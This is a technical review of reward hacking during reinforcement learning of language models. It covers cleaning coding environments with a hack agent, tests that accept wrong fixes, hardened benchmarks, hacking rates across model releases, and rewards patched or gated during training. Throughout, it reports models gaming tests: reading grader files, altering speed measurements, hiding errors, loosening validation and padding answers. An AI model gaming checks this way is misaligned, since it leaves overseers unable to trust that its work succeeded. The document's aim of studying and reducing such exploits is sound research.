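1. Developers removed build logs, leftover fixes, compiled files and later entries in the version history. They blocked access to outside copies of the solution but kept the software that the projects needed to run.
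2. A separate "hack agent" searched the cleaned environments for exploits. It started from examples that Xiaomi had seen in early experiments and also looked for new ones.
3. The developers used its findings to improve the clean-up and access restrictions, then ran the agent again.
4. They repeated the cycle until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen during training, and later rounds kept exposing more. One round of cleaning would therefore have left leaks of both known and new types.

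Xiaomi also checked the tests. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and another agent compared its solutions with the test results. Mismatches suggested that the tests either checked too little and passed wrong solutions, or were too strict and failed correct ones. For tasks with a reference fix, the developers ran the tests eight times to screen out unstable results.

During training, a grader set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before the program calculated advantages. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent of rollouts for both models. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, so there could still have been up to about 500 confirmed hacks per step, and setting their reward to zero may have mattered as much as keeping them rare.

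Xiaomi does not compare these runs with one that skipped the hack agent, so the agent's effect is unclear. The developers had also trained the models on corrected examples of earlier hacking and told them not to retrieve existing solutions. Any of these measures could have lowered the hacking rate.

Policies could still game the tests after the leaks were closed. In separate comparisons, policies trained without a code-quality grader increasingly hid errors, loosened validation and added speculative workarounds to pass the tests. Policies trained with the grader tended to write smaller, more precise changes.

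### What a clean search establishes

A final round with no successful exploit is strong evidence against exploits that the hack agent finds easily. If 100 environments each contained one exploit that the agent found in half of its searches, a round of one search per environment would almost certainly find at least one. If the agent found each exploit in only one search in a hundred, the round would find none 37 per cent of the time, even though all 100 remained. Exploits that the agent cannot find at all would survive any number of rounds.

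The policy also gets many attempts, and reinforcement learning can change what it tries. Xiaomi acknowledges that the policy may find shortcuts the search missed, so the developers kept auditing rollouts during training.

The number of tasks found to have weak tests can depend heavily on which model tries to exploit them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks (22.4 per cent). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 in each of three runs, an average of 57.8 per cent, and on 35 different tasks across all three. Repairing only the tasks that Sonnet 4 exploited would have left at least 24 of those 35 with weak tests.

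A failed attack can also miss flaws that a different kind of check finds. In tests of scientific tasks, an agent based on Sonnet 5.5 failed to exploit any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then introduced known errors into correct outputs and submitted them to the graders of 40 tasks. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including four whose tasks the agent had already attacked without success.

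A search that finds no exploits shows only that a particular attacker found none with a particular amount of effort. This can still be enough for a training run if the policy is no better than that attacker at finding exploits and rarely tries the ones that remain. The search result becomes weaker evidence as the policy improves or the run gets longer.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Rajan checked whether each passing fix was wrong by running it and the reference fix on the same inputs and comparing the results. This check lowered Sonnet 4's success rate at exploiting tasks from 28.6 to 22.4 per cent, because it had submitted only the correct fix on three of the 14 tasks it had appeared to exploit.

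The higher rate for Sonnet 5.5 probably overstates what a policy would find. Rajan showed part of the reference fix to the attacker and told it to write something else, but a policy normally doesn't get that help. Without the reference, Sonnet 5.5 exploited an average of 32.0 per cent of tasks. Some differences from the reference may also be harmless. On inputs that the task description specifically covered, Sonnet 5.5's fixes differed from the reference on 21.8 per cent of tasks when it had seen part of the reference, and on 10.2 per cent when it had not.

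Wrong fixes were less common among solutions that agents wrote while trying to do the task. Rajan checked 873 rollouts from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, but a model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes. The figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent depending on how many reviewers had to agree. In a sample of 384 rewarded rollouts from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the rate of wrong fixes was 2.3 per cent.

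These samples cover different tasks from the attack, and no person labelled the fixes, so the rates are not directly comparable. But the gap is consistent with a flaw being present but rarely exposed, since an attacker deliberately looks for wrong fixes that pass, while a coding agent may seldom produce them.

Repairing the tests proved harder than finding the flaws. Rajan asked a language model to write new tests that would block the exploits. A useful test has to pass with the reference fix and fail with the incorrect fix. In one run, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9 per cent) failed with the reference fix. Adding such a test can make the environment worse, because correct solutions lose their reward. If no solution can pass, the task provides no training signal.

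A model acting as judge often missed these faults. In a run that kept tests that the reference fix failed, the judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The first version of the study, in June 2026, relied on the judge and reported nine of eleven tasks repaired.

Discarding tests that failed with the reference fix raised the number of confirmed repairs to two, but this comparison is unreliable. Because of a file error, the new tests mostly targeted exploits other than those Rajan had confirmed.

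Later repairs did better when Rajan required every new test to pass with the reference fix and fail with the wrong one. In the full set of training data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, 290 of 324 wrong fixes now have such a test, as do all nine in the NVIDIA sample. These repairs are more dependable than the ones the judge had approved, but each test has only been shown to block the wrong fix it was written for, and another wrong fix might still pass.

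Some tests seem to catch wrong fixes beyond those they were written to block. On DeepSWE, another set of coding tasks, Rajan checked passing fixes from five leading models and wrote tests to block 12 wrong ones, which came from four of the five. The tests rejected those 12 and 19 others when run on 437 passing fixes from all the models on the leaderboard. No reviewer has examined the 19, so the tests may have caught more errors or rejected valid solutions.

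Larger repair projects also leave exploits behind. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then exploited 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. It had two attempts at each task, one with the agent's ordinary view and one after seeing the tests. There was no similar attack on the old version, so it is unclear how much the repairs helped.

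Rajan cites another project that did measure the change. It alternated between an attacker and a model that repaired the graders, and reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent.

### The measured effect of hardening

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested the same models before and after changes to their environments. It gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek tasks in data processing, log analysis and software optimisation. Each task had an honest solution, but the models could also take shortcuts such as reading the grader's information, inventing an intermediate result or altering how a program measured its speed.

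The ordinary environments left grading scripts and related files accessible to the agent, as public benchmarks often do. The hardened ones restricted file access, protected the grading process, checked each step and randomised intermediate outputs.

| Environment | Runs with an exploit | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Hardened | 0.8% | 82.8% |

The fall in exploits was far larger than chance would explain, but the change in success was not. Combining all the repairs was much more effective than relying on one, reducing exploits by 87.7 per cent. Protecting the grading process alone reduced them by 41.5 per cent, and restricting file access by 36.9 per cent.

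However, the models had finished training before the experiment, so the result shows only that hardening blocks much of what they already do. It does not show whether a policy trained in the hardened environments would learn new exploits. Automatic rules identified exploits from activity logs and could have missed unfamiliar ones, though a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found none.

Exploit rates in the ordinary environments ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, which took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts, the rates rose to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A rate of zero on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that an environment is safe for training on harder ones.

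Small differences between models deserve little weight. The benchmark gives exploit rates as low as 0.3 per cent for a model on one family of tasks. That is hard to reconcile with its stated sample of ten instances of six steps each, since one exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7 per cent. The range also includes no model newer than Claude Opus 4.5.

### Rates across model releases

When a developer reports less reward hacking in a new model, the cause may be repaired training environments, other changes to training, or a different evaluation. Even evaluations with similar names can produce very different rates. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so any passing solution must cheat. Five leading models cheated on 39 to 76 per cent of its tasks. These rates are much higher than those in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where models could succeed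 without cheating.

Anthropic also uses impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the company's system card (published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

| Task and instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
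| Computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

These tests were separate from the training environments, so repairing the environments could lower the rates only by changing what the model learned. If both models took the same version of each test, the improvement reflects a difference between the models. That difference could come from cleaner training environments, other training methods or both, and the rates alone don't show which.

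Chance may also explain part of the improvement. The coding percentages match counts out of 40. If that was the number of attempts, the two models differed by only three hacks without added instructions. Opus 4.6's higher hacking rate on computer tasks when told not to hack may also be due to chance, though it resembles the cases in which instructions against an exploit seemed to encourage it.

Errors in published results can also make behaviour appear to change between models. Anthropic (2025) revised its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 because the original contained wrong figures for impossible coding tasks. Anyone who compared a later model with the original figures would have mistaken part of that error for a change in behaviour.

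When a test was built also matters, because developers may make choices during training that improve results on existing tests without having the same effect elsewhere. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

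Comparisons between models suggest that training has a large influence on how often they use exploits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found exploits in every leading model it tested, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. It also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. Developers could measure how much repaired environments reduce that effect by training two copies of the same model, one in the original environments and one in the repaired ones, and giving both a test that neither had influenced.

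## Penalties and rubrics rewritten during training

Developers can't fix a reward for counselling replies, stories or research reports before training, as they can fix a coding environment, because its flaws are in how it measures quality and nobody can list them all in advance. Several projects therefore have a second language model write patches for the reward while the policy trains.

### The loop and where it can break

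The methods differ in detail but follow the same cycle:

1. The policy produces rollouts, and the current reward scores them.
2. A second model reads a sample of rollouts and describes behaviour that seems to earn more than it deserves.
3. The program adds a criterion against that behaviour or revises an existing one.
4. Training continues, and a judge applies the new criteria.
5. The program retires criteria that no longer make a difference.

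The work has no natural end, since one exploit can displace another even without a patch.

The second model can describe an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it, and by then training may have reinforced it. The model may also misidentify the feature responsible, so that the new criterion penalises good answers and fails to penalise the exploit. If criteria accumulate faster than the program retires them, the judge has to apply dozens at once, and several may penalise the same behaviour. A judge that resembles the policy may also miss the same flaws. When Liu and colleagues asked their policy model to review the loopholes it had found in simulated regulations, it flagged only 37 per cent of them as exploitative.

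### Dynalize step by step

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, call their version of the loop Dynalize. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks. In the first, it wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, scored by a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, it wrote short stories, scored by a reward model based on human preferences between stories. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 rollouts per step in groups of 16.

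The reward was

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 rollouts from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups. It looks for flaws in the rollouts labeled as scoring above their group's mean, because training already discourages the others. It describes each flaw so that a judge can check for it in a single reply. The program discards a proposed penalty if the evidence comes from only one group, or if a further check finds that an existing penalty covers it. Each round adds at most one penalty to the list, called the penalty buffer.

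A smaller model then checks every rollout against the whole buffer in one pass. A penalty leaves the buffer when no sampled rollout in a step triggers it. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so training does not wait for it.

In a reward model of this type, if one reply scores 0.5 higher than another, there is a 62 per cent chance that a rater would prefer it. One penalty can therefore reverse a slight preference but not a strong one. This may be why the most common habits in the counselling run became much rarer but never disappeared.

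### Replies that began with "Okay"

When Baldo and colleagues trained the counselling policy on the reward model alone, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered such openings. This was probably the penalty against conversational filler, added at step 47, which gives "Okay, so" as an example. None of the five penalties added earlier had stopped them.

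The sampling rule helps to explain the delay. If a habit appears in 1 per cent of rollouts, regardless of the prompt, the chance that a sample includes it in at least two groups is only 4 per cent. The chance rises to 47 per cent when the habit appears in 5 per cent of rollouts, and to 84 per cent when it appears in 10 per cent. GLM 5.2 also has to detect the habit in the sample. Requiring evidence from two groups does, however, prevent a quirk of one prompt from becoming a penalty.

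Opening with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it. But the judge scores one reply at a time and cannot penalise only the excess, so the penalty pushes the policy to avoid the word even where it would sound natural.

### Comparison with the reward model alone

Baldo and colleagues tested both policies on external benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

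| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, steps 150–200 | Stories, best | Stories, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The policy trained on the reward model alone scored higher on the reward model in both tasks but worse on both benchmarks, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. By the end of training, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

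Stopping that run at its best checkpoint would have closed about two-thirds of the late gap in counselling (0.30 of 0.45 points) and three-fifths of the gap in stories. Dynalize's late scores were still higher than the scores at those checkpoints, so the penalties did more than postpone the decline. But Dynalize also declined by the last step, from 3.92 to 3.80 in counselling and from 62.1 to 60.5 in stories.

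Half of the late counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five scales, which rates whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. Dynalize scored 3.66 on that scale, against 2.52 for the reward model alone. On clinical accuracy, it scored 3.73 against 3.54. Dynalize seems to have improved the policy's manner more than its clinical judgement.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and graded the conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize. When two other language models regraded the same conversations, the late gaps were 0.46 and 0.64 points, so the result does not depend on GLM 5.2 being the grader. Baldo and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also did not test a fixed list of penalties, so the gain could come from having penalties at all rather than from updating them during training.

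### A growing list and a retrained reward model

GLM 5.2 added 20 penalties in the counselling run, the last at step 187, and 15 in the story run. The program retired penalties for rare habits, which soon disappeared, but those for common habits stayed, so the buffer tended to grow.

Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, apply to explanations of why an exercise works or why a symptom matters. Either the policy kept lecturing in new ways or the check for duplicates was too lenient. If all five were active, a response with one explanation that triggered them all would lose 2.5 points, enough to cancel a 92 per cent preference. A patient who needed the explanation would then be less likely to get it. In the story run, the program retired a penalty for excessive length and had to restore it with a new description at step 45.

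Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They took about 15,000 pairs of replies from training, each with a well-scored reply that triggered no penalty and another that triggered at least one, and added them to the original set of about 30,000 examples. A policy trained on the new reward model alone again improved on MindEval and then declined, while its reward kept rising.

When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model, GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first list. But at least six cover familiar habits, such as asking several questions at once or repeating the patient's words, so the retraining had apparently not removed the reward for these. Most of the earlier penalties had targeted wordiness, and that correction may have gone too far, because one new penalty was for ending a conversation with a curt "Night."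 or "Talk soon."

Longer conversations with a simulated patient did not prevent hacking either. The reward model now received the policy's earlier replies and might have penalized repetition, but the benchmark score still fell as the reward rose.

### Rubrics that change with a research agent

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, use the loop to reward good behaviour as well as to penalise exploits. They trained Qwen3-8B to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. Each training question has its own rubric, and the score is

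score = sum of (weight × judge's mark) ÷ sum of the positive weights

where the judge's mark is 0, 0.5 or 1 and an undesirable feature has a negative weight.

Before training, GPT-4.1 writes several permanent criteria for each question after a web search. During training, it reads the policy's answers and search results and adds criteria that separate better answers from worse ones. These may reward a useful fact that one rollout found, or penalise a trick such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. The new criteria also apply to the rollouts that prompted them, so the policy does not keep gaining reward from an exploit for several more steps after GPT-4.1 spots it.

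The program drops any added criterion that gives every rollout in the group the same mark. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps only those ranked highest, which limits the length of the list. If the marks are all 0 or 1, a criterion that half the rollouts meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that only one in eight meets has 0.33. The program may therefore drop a criterion against a rare exploit and keep one about an ordinary difference in quality. It also drops a criterion against an exploit that every rollout uses. This has no immediate effect, because an equal deduction changes no advantages, but the criterion is then missing if a later rollout avoids the exploit.

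Shao and colleagues demonstrate the negative criteria on a single question, a request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, which is a technique for answering from retrieved documents. Some of the policy's answers contained Python code. GPT-4.1 added criteria against irrelevant code, and answers containing code became less common than under a fixed rubric. The fixed rubric was a weak baseline, because it asked only that the answer mention the first paper on the technique.

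In the full task, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the final model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement probably did not depend on changing the rubrics.

How the developers wrote the fixed rubrics mattered about as much. Training started from an earlier checkpoint that averaged 54.7. After 500 steps, the average was 54.8 with a single general rubric, 55.6 with question-specific rubrics written from a model's memory, and 56.7 with question-specific rubrics written after a web search. The gain with the search-based rubrics came almost entirely from one benchmark of scientific reports, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8.

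The researchers also tested a judge that might share the policy's blind spots. Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had built the policy, both wrote and applied the rubrics. After 1,000 steps the average benchmark score had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when OpenAI models did both jobs. Training with a judge no stronger than the original policy therefore still improved the reports. The researchers compared only benchmark scores, so it is unclear whether Qwen3-8B missed more exploits than the OpenAI models. The models with the highest training reward did not always have the highest benchmark scores, and the researchers suggest that policies may have adapted to the training judge's preferences.

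### Changing how the reward is put together

A correct new criterion may still be too weak to stop an exploit. Suppose a judge marks an essay on nine criteria and the reward is the average. An essay full of invented statistics gets 0.9 on each, and a plainer, honest essay gets 0.8. The second model adds a tenth criterion to penalize the invention, on which the first essay gets 0 and the honest one 0.8. The averages are now 0.81 and 0.80, so the essay with invented statistics still earns more reward. Subtracting 0.3 from its original average instead would leave it with 0.6.

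*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the second model make changes of this kind. Its program represents the reward as a graph. Some nodes score a response with a continuous mark, a checklist or a deduction for a flaw, and others combine the scores. The second model can change the criteria, how a node scores or how the program combines the scores.

The program reviews recent rollouts every five steps and proposes several alternative rewards. It then scores the same rollouts with the current reward and each alternative. It adopts an alternative only if it corrects the exploit, leaves the rewards of sound responses intact and still distinguishes between responses to the same prompt. Testing patches on real rollouts before using them in training guards against a wrong diagnosis.

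Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and roleplay. The table gives benchmark scores, averaged over three judge models, and how often a separate audit found hacking patterns in the responses. The researchers defined these patterns before comparing the methods and hid them from the model that revised the reward.

| Training reward | Writing | Roleplay | Hacking, writing | Hacking, roleplay |
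|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric for each task | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.2 | 59.6 | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| EvoRS, changing criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 | – | – |
| EvoRS's final reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | – | – |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% |

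In writing, EvoRS beat the better fixed rubric by only half a point, but with less than half the rate of hacking. In roleplay, it led by almost six points, and both fixed rubrics left the policy worse than the original model. Changing only the criteria produced little of the roleplay gain, so the way the reward scored and combined the criteria seems to have mattered more than the criteria themselves.

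EvoRS's final reward did little better than an ordinary fixed rubric when Li and colleagues used it to train a new policy from the first step. This suggests that patches don't simply accumulate until the reward is sound, since the new policy should then have benefited from all of them at once. Each version of the reward may have suited the policy being trained at the time, so that a new policy trained on the last version found exploits the old one had never tried. However, the result comes from one comparison, and chance may account for part of it.

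Testing the patches also seems to have helped. The roleplay score fell to 62.5 when the program no longer chose between alternatives, and to 63.9 when it could not reject an update. With the larger Qwen3-8B policy, EvoRS raised the score by less, from 64.5 to 66.4, while fixed rubrics for each question lowered it to 62.0.

The poor result for DR Tulu's method deserves some caution, because Li and colleagues ran it themselves on tasks it was not designed for. Its rubrics draw on facts that the policy finds by searching, and fiction and roleplay tasks involve few such facts.

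### Patches that block the wording

SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems from Liu and colleagues, is a harder test of continual patching. Gemini-3-flash, a Google model, writes a patch for each successful loophole. It also translates the policy's plans into actions, uses instructions hidden from the policy to work out their consequences, and calculates the scores.

The patches were often too narrow because they followed a plan's wording. For example, a hypothetical rule against paying a rival to delay a cheaper drug might still allow an overpriced supply contract with the same rival. Liu and colleagues saw this in their drug patent and credit card environments, where later plans kept the structure of the exploit but adopted the language of the patches.

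They extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments. The best score is the highest that any single plan achieved.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Iteration with the best score | Plans that passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
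| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the number of loopholes kept growing. But in four of the five environments, no plan passed in the last iteration, so the patches had apparently stopped the policy from earning points there, at least for the moment. This makes it less surprising that its plans still used the old mechanism. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing, so when every plan breaks one, they all earn the same reward and training does not push the policy to change. It is also unclear whether an honest plan could still have passed 58 patches, because the researchers do not report testing one.

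A separate test compared loopholes found by reinforcement learning with those found by EvoPrompt, an evolutionary search that combines and varies plans without retraining the model. Gemini-3-flash estimated how many independent patches each loophole would need, and the averages were similar for the two methods. The program then pooled the plans and closed the most common remaining loophole in each of five rounds. Plans from reinforcement learning lasted much longer, while many of EvoPrompt's failed quickly as the shared patches accumulated. The number of patches a loophole needs when considered alone is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

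All these results depend on Gemini-3-flash, which simulated the outcomes, wrote the patches and determined which plans survived. Human annotators accepted 89.8 per cent of a sample of its translations of plans into actions. They also agreed with it in 93 of 100 cases on whether a plan exploited the loophole that a real amendment had closed. These checks do not cover the quality of the patches or the decisions about which plans survived.

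Liu and colleagues also found that the policy could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. They take this as evidence that the policy was exploiting the rules rather than the simulator's preferences. The evidence is weak, because reinforcement learning can strengthen any behaviour that scores well, even if the policy cannot predict the scores.

The matching can also be very broad. One airline plan counted as exploiting nine of the ten loopholes that later amendments closed. It combined "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller gets off at a stopover because a ticket for the longer journey is cheaper, with advice to carry only hand luggage and keep frequent-flyer accounts separate. When a patch forbids one part of such a plan, the policy can drop that part and submit the rest.

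## Changing the form of the reward or the update

The programs in the last section revised the reward each time a second model detected a new exploit. Developers can instead change how the parts of the reward combine, or how the reward determines the update, so that one change removes the incentive for many exploits. These changes have their own requirements, such as a reliable measure of correctness or a set of clean training examples.

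### A search agent rewarded for good habits

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent that he trained from the open model Qwen3-4B. An agent that guesses from memory can be as accurate as one that searches and reads, so he rewarded good habits as well as correct answers. His first reward added five terms:

reward = F1 + a × grounding − b × cost − c × redundancy − d × invalid actions

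F1 again measures word overlap with the reference, and grounding measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. The other three terms penalise tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls.

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad |
| 1,416, with twice the length limit | Collapsed again | Bad |

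Verma's table lists only about one query per question at step 1,000, with grounding at 88 per cent, though he writes that the agent learned to search a lot and to produce answers that looked grounded. One query fits the reward formula better than many would, because the formula penalises each call and gives no credit for searching itself. An agent could score well by searching once and building its answer from the words it found, whether or not they answered the question.

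Exact match fell by 6.9 points, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Early in the project, Verma chose checkpoints using about 36 questions from each data set. If the two averages came from six sets of that size, each would have a margin of error of about six points. Two later tests of his best agent, both with 500 questions per set, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and he has not resolved the difference. The decline itself is easier to believe because the run later collapsed.

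The second collapse shows that the length limit was not the whole problem. Verma goes further and concludes that the reward's structure was the root cause. His later experiments weaken this conclusion, because another run with an additive reward got worse but did not collapse. That run apparently used Clip-Cov, a change to the update that limits updates from the tokens on which the policy is becoming overconfident fastest. Some of the original instability may therefore have come from the update.

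He also argues that changing the weights would only have replaced one exploit with another, because some mixture of habits would always earn reward without a correct answer. However, he reports no additive run with different weights. His argument is strongest for questions the agent can't yet answer, because when every answer in a group is wrong, even tiny weights determine the entire update, as tiny search penalties do. When the answers differ in F1 and the weights are small, the answers with the highest F1 would usually still score highest.

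### Paying for habits only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy is a correctness gate. He groups the four habit terms into one number, aux, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × aux

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), so σ(F1) rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The gate, F1 × σ(F1), is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The table shows both rewards for four invented answers.

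| Answer | F1 | aux | Additive reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, good habits | 0 | +0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad habits | 0 | −0.2 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Half right, bad habits | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Right, good habits | 1 | +0.6 | 1.60 | 1.44 |

The additive reward ranks a wrong answer with good habits above a half-right answer. The gate reverses that order and still gives the highest reward to a right answer with good habits.

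Verma says that a smooth gate is better than an on-off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. This should not matter under GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. His sounder reason is that a smooth gate gives partly correct answers some credit for good habits, so the policy can learn from them before it gets many answers fully right.

The gate also removes penalties from wrong answers, as the two wrong answers in the table show. This can be useful for search penalties, since an agent that is failing may need to search more. But it also removes penalties for malformed tool calls, which preceded the collapse of the office agent in *MACO-RL*. Developers may therefore want to keep some penalties even when the answer is wrong.

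Developers also need to cap the penalties inside the gate. If aux falls below about −1.37, a perfect answer earns a negative reward while a wrong answer still earns zero, so the agent would do better to answer incorrectly.

Verma warns that gating the habit terms fails when nearly every answer has an F1 of zero, because those terms then disappear and the agent gets no signal to learn from. He suggests fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

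How well a multiplied reward works also depends on its measure of correctness. The medical agent's reward was already multiplicative, but its base included points for length, so a wrong answer could still receive most of the checker's bonus. Replacing that base with F1 alone might not have been enough. F1 averaged about 0.2 for those long answers, and at that value Verma's gate would let through about 11 per cent of the habit terms. If F1 barely differed between answers, even these reduced terms would determine the update.

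Verma's comparisons suggest that the gate helped, although each seems to rest on a single run. The agent rewarded for F1 alone collapsed and made needless tool calls, and he stopped its training around step 600. With the additive reward and Clip-Cov, the agent continued training but had worse results. He has not finished the runs that remove one habit term at a time, so it is unclear which terms matter.

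His best gated agent averaged 28.2 per cent exact match on six question sets, against 33.9 per cent for the published three-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent, which it beat on two of the six. If the tests are comparable, 28.2 per cent is only slightly above what the additive agent had reached by step 500, so the gate probably helped mainly by preventing the later decline.

### The same gate on a judge that searches

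In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared gated and ungated rewards more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge that reads a question and two long answers, searches Wikipedia, research papers or medical literature for evidence, and picks the better answer. The judge earned 1 for a correct pick and another 0.5 for choosing the right search tool, but only if the pick was correct.

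When the researchers gave the judge the tool bonus whether or not its pick was correct, it searched excessively during both training and evaluation. They call this reward hacking and attribute it to rewarding tool use on questions that the judge got wrong. When they rewarded only the correct pick, the judge avoided its tools, wrote shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate. The gated reward avoided both problems.

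Doubling the tool bonus inside the gate did not change accuracy by a statistically significant amount (86.9 per cent in one version and 89.6 per cent in the other). This fits Verma's view that the form of a reward can matter more than its weights. However, the ablation does not include search counts, so the size of either problem is unclear.

The gate's success here is a little surprising. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so the gate opens for about half of blind guesses. It also doesn't penalize extra searches on questions the judge gets right.

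Without a tool bonus, the judge searched too little, whereas Verma's agent made too many tool calls when rewarded for F1 alone. This may be because the judge can get half of the available reward by guessing, while an agent that has to produce a name or date will usually guess wrong. Under an outcome-only reward, the number of searches depends on the policy's existing tendencies and on how much searching increases the reward, so the same kind of reward can lead to too few searches in one task and too many in another.

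### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A gate needs a dependable test of correctness, which advice and explanations often lack. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep an ordinary rubric but ignore a random share of its criteria at each training step. Their method works in four steps:

1. A judge marks every criterion in the rubric for each answer, in a single call.
2. For each prompt, the program randomly drops a fraction f of the criteria but keeps at least three.
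3. It scores every answer to that prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the answers stay comparable.
4. At the next step, it draws a new selection.

Suppose one answer beats its group on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another beats the group on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. Both lead by 4 on the full rubric. If the program independently drops each criterion half the time, both lead by 2 on average, but the first answer loses its whole lead at half of the steps, and the second at only one in sixteen.

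Dropout therefore makes narrow advantages less reliable without making them smaller on average. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise slows the learning of shortcuts that satisfy only one criterion, but they present this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, independently graded answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

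| Training | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% dropout | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

With the full rubric, the training judge's scores kept rising after the stronger judge's had peaked. By late training, the science policy filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit. With dropout, the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric.

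Stopping the ordinary science run at its best checkpoint would have given 67.5 per cent, about ten points more than dropout's late average. But finding that checkpoint requires regular grading by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge. Dropout is most useful when developers can't afford that grading or don't know when to stop training.

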